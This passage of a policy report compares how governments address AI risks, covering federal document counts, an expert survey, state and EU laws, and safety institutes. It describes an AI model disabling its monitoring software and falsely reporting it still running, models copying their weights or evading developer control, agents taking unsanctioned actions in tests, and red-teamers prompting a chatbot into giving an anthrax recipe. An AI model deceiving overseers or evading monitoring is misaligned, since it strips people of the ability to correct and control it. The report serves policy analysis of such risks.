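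Federal drafters wrote about unreliable systems almost seven times as often as about systems with goals of their own. Security flaws in AI systems, another kind of robustness failure, appear in 332 documents (48.5%), more than any other risk. A broader count of documents about losing control would also include dangerous capabilities and the gradual loss of human agency, which appears in 64 documents. Even if no document mentioned more than one of these three risks, the total would be 225, fewer than the 261 on robustness alone.

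Fairness gets much less attention than reliability. Unfair discrimination appears in 87 documents, compared with 123 for dangerous capabilities. A second fairness category, for systems that work less well for some groups, appears in 84. Some documents presumably mention both fairness categories, so the number that mention at least one is between 87 and 171, which could be above or below the count for dangerous capabilities. Present failures as a group are therefore ahead mainly because of reliability and security.

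Documents that mention discrimination are the most likely of the four groups to propose something definite. Established civil rights law probably helps. Hung and colleagues suggest more generally that risks get more operational detail when they fit established regulatory categories such as privacy and security. Their figures do not support this well, since depth is 26.1% for privacy and 22.0% for security flaws, about the same as for AI pursuing its own goals.

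Only ten federal documents in six years set out substantive measures against AI pursuing its own goals. With so few, reclassifying four documents would change the depth by more than ten percentage points, but it would not change the conclusion that drafters rarely addressed the risk in detail.

### How the experts rated the same risks

If experts considered misaligned AI a minor danger, drafters might have been right to write so little about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about the same 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

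The main question was how likely each level of harm was over five years "Assuming Business as Usual", MIT FutureTech's phrase for no additional safeguards specific to AI. Experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They then did the same assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The average expert gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards and 12% with them. For AI pursuing its own goals, the figures were about 17% and 9%. Unfair discrimination and lack of robustness were not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. With safeguards, the experts gave each a chance of between 5% and 10% of causing a catastrophe.

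With safeguards in place, the experts' figures for lack of robustness and for AI pursuing its own goals differ by a factor of two at most, while the numbers of documents covering each risk differ by a factor of almost seven. This suggests, but does not prove, that federal drafters neglected misaligned AI relative to expert concern. Attention need not be proportional to danger. Hospitals, armies and tax offices may each need their own rules on reliability, whereas a single good law could cover the few companies that train frontier models.

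"Catastrophe" also has an unusually broad meaning here, covering more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. One expert thought that even with precautions, it would be hard to keep the damage from AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would reach the financial threshold without any single disaster. The broad definition lets readers compare fairness risks with loss of control, but two experts who both answered 10% may have been imagining very different events.

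The experts were not neutral either. They rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the estimates for discrimination and for misaligned AI come from partly different people, who may each think their own subject important. Some had volunteered. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, although superforecasters have recently been worse at predicting AI progress. The panel is also poor evidence of what governments think. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions policymakers from national governments among the participants, but only 12 of the 227 experts whose employer is recorded worked for a government.

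All the experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, the concentration of power, chosen by 23.5%, and dangerous capabilities, chosen by 21.6%. Unfair discrimination, lack of robustness and AI pursuing its own goals were outside the top five. As in the survey of national security officials, misuse worried people more than either kind of malfunction.

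Federal documents partly match these concerns. Concentration of power appears in only 21, and only one treats it substantively. Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks is harder to count, because Hung and colleagues swapped its definition with the one for fraud in their appendix. The number is 112 if the label is right, or 160 if the definition is. Either way, misuse appears in several times as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals.

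### Which parts of the economy the documents cover

The federal government has written mostly about its own work. National security appears in 415 of the documents and the rest of public administration in 392, and about two thirds of those mentions are substantive. Finance and insurance appear in only 93, although the experts rated that sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. (An Australian bank paid for the expert survey and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the results.) An American equivalent of the Dutch benefits scandal would therefore fall in one of the sectors the documents cover most, and a biased lending system in one they cover much less.

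Hung and colleagues combine the two sets of data into a score for each sector. They convert the vulnerability rating *r*, which runs from 1 to 5, to a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the share of documents on a given risk that also mention the sector:

Divergence = (*r* − 1)/4 − share of documents

Finance has the largest overall divergence on this measure, but the size of the score means little. A sector rated 5 would score zero only if it appeared in every document on a risk, so almost every sector looks neglected. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores only to rank sectors.

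### Limits of the federal count

The researchers weighted proposed and enacted texts equally. A member of Congress can introduce a bill knowing that it will fail, so the count measures what people in government thought worth writing down more than what they did. It is evidence about statements and plans, and only occasionally about binding duties.

The documents also vary widely in importance. One is a single section of a flood forecasting law that creates a research fellowship in hydrology and mentions machine learning as a possible topic. It counts as much as an executive order on AI. Nobody would expect it to discuss loss of control, so a document that covers few risks is not always neglecting the others. Counting can also overstate concern about a risk. Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 mentions "imperfect alignment" only to argue that delay is worse, but it could still count as a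 document that mentions the risk.

Depth has a similar weakness. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law but carry no penalty for ignoring it. On the MIT scale, detailed guidance could score 3 while a short, enforceable prohibition scored 2. Prabhakar and colleagues propose assessing all of a country's official instruments together and recording legal force separately from clarity and resources.

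AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. Long-standing laws against discrimination in lending, housing and employment apply whether or not the decision involved software, and hospitals and banks have their own safety rules. But hardly any general law deals with an AI system that resists its operators, so if the study had included all relevant law, the federal government would probably look even more focused on present failures. Classified documents are also missing, and some of them may discuss the most capable models.

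The totals cover six years and parts of three presidential terms, so they do not show changes of direction such as President Trump's retreat from rules on algorithmic discrimination. They also end before Mythos, the security incidents of summer 2026 and the companies' calls for a slowdown. The study therefore cannot show whether the alarm of 2026 changed what the government wrote, but it is a good baseline for judging that.

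### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places in this position, including the European Union, Kenya and Nigeria, as of 30 July 2026. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but these fall below the frontier on estimated computing power. The paper is a working draft, though specialists in the jurisdictions checked many of its findings.

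Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions, so that a whole statute and a minor section of another would not count equally. They looked for duties to assess severe risks, arrangements for evaluating models, prohibitions, and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these four areas. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally requires a developer to evaluate its model. Several have set up bodies to study models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

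The mapping covers loss of control less than its subject might suggest, because its four areas are kinds of duties rather than dangers. Schwab and colleagues mention "behavior that resists correction or shutdown" as one of the risks that set general-purpose models apart from narrower systems, along with help in making weapons and offensive hacking, but they do not treat such behavior as a separate area of governance.

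Their most relevant finding is that governments prohibit what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. If no prohibition covers both, only about one in five concerns capabilities. Bans on uses do little about an agent that copies itself to another computer against its user's wishes, since the user has done nothing forbidden.

The existing arrangements are much better suited to present failures. The binding duties fall mostly on companies and agencies that use AI, and four in five of the responsible bodies had their powers before governments began regulating general-purpose AI. A data protection authority, for example, can already investigate a biased benefits system. However, Schwab and colleagues did not set out to measure attention to fairness or reliability, so their figures cannot show which worry these governments consider more important.

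Weak rules for developers may also reflect a lack of power more than a lack of concern. A foreign government cannot easily license a company that trains its models in California. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, thinks such governments have little chance of constraining frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use the models. Researchers disagree about whether even the European Union can do more. A developer can give European customers extra documents and sell the same model elsewhere with fewer disclosures, which would limit the effect of European rules. But if the rules require safety measures in the model itself, making a separate version for each market may cost more than applying European standards everywhere.

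Leicht's argument is a reasonable excuse for not imposing duties on foreign developers, but a weaker one for creating an evaluation body without powers, because a government controls which systems its own hospitals and ministries buy. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries could close some of the gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

The date of the mapping also matters. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action in 19 cases across ten evaluation runs. No legislature could have responded to these findings by the end of that month.

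### American and Chinese documents

The United States and China, which build most frontier models, have described some of the risks in similar terms. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, reading the Chinese ones in the original. They marked 430 passages and judged how far the two countries agreed on each risk.

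| Risk | Agreement between American and Chinese documents |
|---|---|
| Poor reliability | Strong |
| Lack of robustness | Moderate |
| Bias and discrimination | Moderate |
| Dangerous capabilities | Moderate |

These ratings measure similarity, not how much attention a risk gets, so two governments could agree perfectly about a risk that each mentions once. Both sides use "reliability" to mean that a system does what it should without failing, and a Chinese standard requires specific tests for it. Both mention ethnicity, sex and religion when they discuss bias, but the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledges that its model may not account for biases that matter outside China.

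Chinese and American documents are less similar in how they treat dangerous capabilities. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked whether AI would make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons than existing tools did. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed that information as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. A 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or evades human control, but found that American documents discussed the subject much more widely.

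That last finding is now out of date, because much of the American material came from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. It also doesn't compare governments alone, since companies wrote 16 of the 44 documents, including 13 of the 30 Chinese ones. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how consistently they had classified the passages.

China has since become more explicit about loss of control. Its cybersecurity authorities warned in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework also covers failures of present systems, such as bias, poor robustness and unreliable output.

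The framework is guidance and creates no penalties of its own, so it is better evidence of what Chinese officials believe and plan than of how cautious they are. Even so, it gives loss of control more prominence than most American federal documents do. China may be racing, but its officials have acknowledged the danger in writing, which fits badly with the argument, common in Washington, that the United States is in no position to worry about the risk while China races ahead.

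## What binding laws require

Laws with penalties are better evidence of caution than official documents, which can name a danger without obliging anyone to act on it. As of December 2026, these laws do not match the document counts, in which reliability came far ahead of misaligned AI. Duties on the developers of the most advanced models are in force in the European Union and California, but several of the main AI laws on present failures are not. The EU has postponed its rules on accuracy, robustness and data quality until at least December 2027, and Colorado repealed its law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect.

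Legislators do not necessarily worry more about loss of control than about present failures. Older general laws already cover many of those failures, but hardly any cover loss of control. The new laws on advanced models also require less than the postponed European rules. They mostly make large companies describe their precautions and follow them, whereas the European rules would require systems to work properly.

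| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes, such as hiring | Accuracy, robustness, good data, human oversight | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of software that materially influences important decisions about consumers | Notice, records, human review | Up to $20,000 per violation | No, from January 2027 |
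| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicide prevention, extra protection for minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
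| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. These rules cover fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They also cover AI built into some products that already have safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

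The rules address fairness, reliability and robustness. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and developers must check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. A system must withstand faults and attacks and remain accurate enough for its purpose throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The rules cover AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so they would probably have applied to the Dutch tax administration's fraud software and required its developers to look for bias before anyone used it.

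The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The amendments postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. This is reasonable, because neither a company nor a regulator can easily tell whether a hiring tool is accurate enough if nobody has defined "enough". But the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The sixteen-month delay will therefore leave more systems outside the rules even after they take effect,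 although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

The amendments also strengthened some protections. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This helps because a company that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity will struggle to find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. From December 2026, the amendments also ban more practices, mainly to stop software that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

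### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the most ambitious American attempt to stop AI from making unfair decisions. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how software treats or affects groups such as races or sexes. Users would also have had to assess a system's impact every year. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original never took effect.

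Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, applies when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes its focus as notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

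Discrimination in lending or hiring is still illegal in Colorado, and a notice may prompt a rejected applicant to ask for a human review. But the new law does not require companies to check whether their software rejects one group more often. Usually only the company can check this, because it requires comparing thousands of decisions and an applicant sees only one.

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new AI law, called the 2024 law it replaced "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to wider fears of overregulation, such as those behind the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement in May 2026 to delay its own rules.

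### Chatbots and children

Laws to protect children from chatbots have met less resistance. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations that can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images.

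This law is partly about reliability, since a chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm is not working as intended. It is much narrower than the European rules and would not cover a chatbot that gave the same teenager wrong medical advice. But it lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. By contrast, Colorado's new law and the three state laws on frontier models leave enforcement to public officials.

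Identifiable victims probably helped. A mother whose son had died after long conversations with a chatbot campaigned for the bill.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

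- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Under the last item, three states' laws cover loss of control, but only where the possible damage is very large. The requirement of a single incident also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as a hiring model unfairly rejecting a million people or a society slowly handing its decisions to AI.

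The EU uses a broader term, "systemic risk", which the AI Act ties to "the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the European market, because of a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Large-scale discrimination could therefore count. The Act leaves the details to the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Developers who follow the code must always assess this risk, along with those from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a Georgetown research centre.

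Unfairness and unreliability are not on that list of four, but the code does include them as possible causes of systemic risk, under the names "discriminatory bias" and "lack of performance reliability". They appear close to power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The drafters evidently thought that an ordinary defect in a sufficiently powerful model could endanger society.

None of these laws mentions human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. The state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. It counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they at least equal those of the leading general-purpose models, so it compares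 models with each other rather than with people. The code comes closest to addressing human-level AI when it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk.

Legislators use computing power as a rough measure of danger instead of defining AGI. If a new method produced a human-level system with fewer than 10^26 operations, the state laws would not cover it. The European Commission can designate additional models based on factors such as their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, but the legislature would have to make the change.

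### What developers of advanced models must do

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

Developers who sign the code also promise to use their risk assessments to decide whether to keep developing or selling a model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

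California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which matters because a company's most capable model may be one it hasn't released.

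The legislators wrote in the statute that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The main change is that breaking the promises in a framework can now cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the penalty. A company can weaken its promises as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore enforces companies' own promises more than any particular level of safety. Developers with lower revenue must also report incidents but are not subject to the civil penalties.

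New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, in June 2025, that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) drops the ban and largely copies California's law. But it also requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay for its work, and it lets the office add reporting requirements without new legislation.

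The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of its report. However, the auditor checks whether the developer follows the statute and its own framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework could still get a clean report. The law firm Akerman compares the act to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves others to judge them.

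LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, with sponsors from both parties. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Such wide agreement suggests that both parties now see concern about catastrophic risk as respectable, but also that the law places little burden on the leading companies. None of the three state laws lets an official block the release of a model because it is too dangerous.

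### When a model evades control in a test

Suppose that in December 2026 a large developer is testing a frontier model. The model switches off its monitoring software, falsely reports that the software is still running, and continues unobserved. Engineers find out the next morning and stop the model. Nobody is hurt, and the model never leaves the company's computers.

| Rules | Who would receive a report | Deadline | Is a report due in this case? |
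|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Depends on the purpose of the test and the risk revealed |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not until January 2027, then as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Not until January 2027, then as in California |
| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably not as a serious incident |

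California requires a developer to report when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against it to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk has materially increased. The law makes an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so engineers who were testing whether a model would deceive them would not have to report that it did. If the model deceived them during a test of its programming skills, they would have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, provided that it met the risk standard.

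A model that escaped through a software flaw without deceiving anyone might not count as an incident unless it injured someone or caused a catastrophe. An escape during training like the one that led OpenAI to pause in September could fall into the same gap. Legislators chose some of these limits deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some incident categories to those that actually cause harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

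Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. If the model had copied its own weights (the numbers that determine how it works) out of secure storage, the developer would probably have five days, because the code counts such copying as a breach. The night's events look more like a "near miss", which can oblige the developer to update its safety report on a model already on the market and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. If the model was unreleased, the AI Office might learn nothing until the model went on sale.

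California has a good reason for its exception. Researchers who try to provoke deception will often find it, and a company that had to report every case might run fewer tests. But carefully designed tests may also provide the clearest warnings, and state officials would learn of them later, in summary form, if at all. Requiring a short confidential notice of serious test results, without calling them incidents, would inform officials without treating careful testing as a failure.

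### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace conflicting state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains these instructions:

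- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must identify "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for some federal broadband funding, as far as the law allows.
- Agencies must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such laws or agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones.
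- Presidential advisers must draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

The order threatens laws on both worries, though it names only one law, Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said "may even force AI models to produce false results". The commerce secretary must also look for rules that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. This exposes the laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require disclosure. Child-safety laws are better protected because the draft bill must not override them if they are lawful. That exemption does not bind the task force, however, which could still challenge a law like SB 243.

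Trump's argument about false results has some merit. A model can predict accurately that one group repays loans less often, and a lender trying to avoid unequal outcomes might adjust the prediction. But many unfair decisions are also factually wrong, like the fraud accusations against Dutch parents, and correcting them makes a system both fairer and more accurate. Colorado had required reasonable care, which companies could have shown without making a model produce false results.

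The pressure seems to have affected laws on discrimination and laws on catastrophic risk differently. Colorado dropped its discrimination duty five months after the order. Other causes contributed, as its legislators had been trying to revise the law ever since they passed it. The order did not deter states from regulating catastrophic risk. New York completed its law on frontier models in March, and Illinois passed a stricter one in May.

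There is a good case for a single federal law. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a rule made in California affects people in Texas who never voted for it. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers. Differences between state laws create practical problems too. From January, a developer could have to report one incident to four state offices on two different deadlines while its engineers are trying to contain it. Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork".

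The objection to the order is that it attacks state protections before any federal ones exist to replace them. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that earlier attempts in Congress to block state laws drew criticism from both parties and from some governors. The argument that state laws form a patchwork is also weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and small start-ups, whose compliance costs the order emphasises, fall below the revenue threshold for most duties. The argument is stronger for discrimination rules, which vary more between states and can bind employers that merely buy hiring software.

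The states have also made it easy for Congress to reduce the duplication. Officials in California and New York can let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole law if the federal rules also required comparable audits. A federal law as strong as the state ones could therefore simplify reporting without overriding them. That would not settle the dispute over laws like Colorado's original one, because Trump objects to what it required as well as to the number of state laws.

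## Institutions, staff and money

Someone has to read the safety frameworks that California and the European Union now require, and check whether the models behave as the companies claim. Paying people to do this is better evidence of seriousness than a speech, because the money can't then be spent on anything else. The bodies that governments have created for advanced AI are small, and two of the American ones have no money of their own. Larger, older agencies handle most failures of present systems, but they rarely report their AI spending separately, so any claim about which concern gets more money depends heavily on what one counts.

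| Body | Money and staff | Power over developers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £360 million over an unstated period, more than 100 technical staff | None | Misuse and loss of control |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10–15 million a year, depending on the source | None | Misuse and security |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Works for the Commission, which can fine developers and restrict models | Both worries |
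| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | No money of its own, made up of officials with other jobs | None | Human-level AI, including rivals' |
| Super Intelligence Force | No budget, led by four officials with other jobs | None of its own | American leadership, misuse and control of models |

### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the institute's purpose as "understanding advanced AI risks and translating that knowledge into action" and describes it as the world's biggest and best-resourced team doing such work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its staff at roughly 100, while the institute counts more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Technical staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000,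 and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

The staff mainly test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they can manipulate people. In one test, they sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. They have found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have tested. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. It also studies whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which matters a great deal for the risk of losing control of AI.

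The institute has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their best models. It depends on their goodwill, so a company that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating.

When the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on controlling advanced AI, and that July it launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund that began with about £15 million. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told DIGIT that misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control". OpenAI and Microsoft later added money, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which presents alignment as a way to build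 trust and speed up AI adoption.

This is one of the clearest cases of a government choosing between the two worries. It kept loss of control as a concern, but the choice applied to only one institute. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can still act on biased software, though their budgets also cover many other things.

### America's centre

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its full title. CAISI kept the job of testing commercial models through voluntary agreements, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick did not name loss of control among these risks.

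In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, had already revised its agreement with outside research partners. It removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias". Both countries therefore kept security testing but dropped fairness. Only Britain said explicitly that it would keep working on loss of control.

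Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. Congress allocated it $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. NIST put the figure at $11.0 million in budget slides from June 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports an operating budget of $15 million and considers it far too small for the centre's tasks, which include monitoring advanced AI and developing ways to evaluate it.

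The British figure of £360 million, or about $480 million, is not directly comparable because the New York Times does not report how many years it covers. Even over ten years, it would be $48 million a year, more than three times the highest American figure.

CAISI may get more money. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). NIST planned to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The stated aims of the increase are to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The money could still pay for good tests, but those aims are weak evidence that the administration has become more cautious.

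NIST planned to increase CAISI's funding by $17.0 million, the same amount as its planned increase for AI as a whole. That leaves no net growth for its other AI research, including any work on measuring reliability or bias. The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, although NIST intended to protect its investments in AI.

CAISI's legal position is also weak, since a commerce secretary could change its name and purpose with an announcement. A bill published by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu would write the centre into statute, which would make such changes harder.

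### The EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act gives the AI Office the job of contributing to the "implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI systems and general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American institutes, it is backed by legal powers, which allow the Commission to demand information, fine developers and restrict models.

In 2025 the Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff. They included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI in industry and public services, so the total is a poor measure of how many could examine a frontier model. A better measure is probably the Commission's new team on AI risks, which had 38 officials when McNeil described it in July 2026. The office is responsible for both concerns and draws on wider Commission budgets, so it is hard to separate its spending on each.

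### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has given one American body an explicit duty to prepare for human-level AI. Rounds (2025), a Republican senator from South Dakota, first proposed it in a bill as the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". House and Senate negotiators put a version into the annual defence bill in December 2025, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. They renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI in its duties.

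The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its co-chairs. The other members include the second-highest officers of the armed services. They must meet at least every three months, and their duties include:

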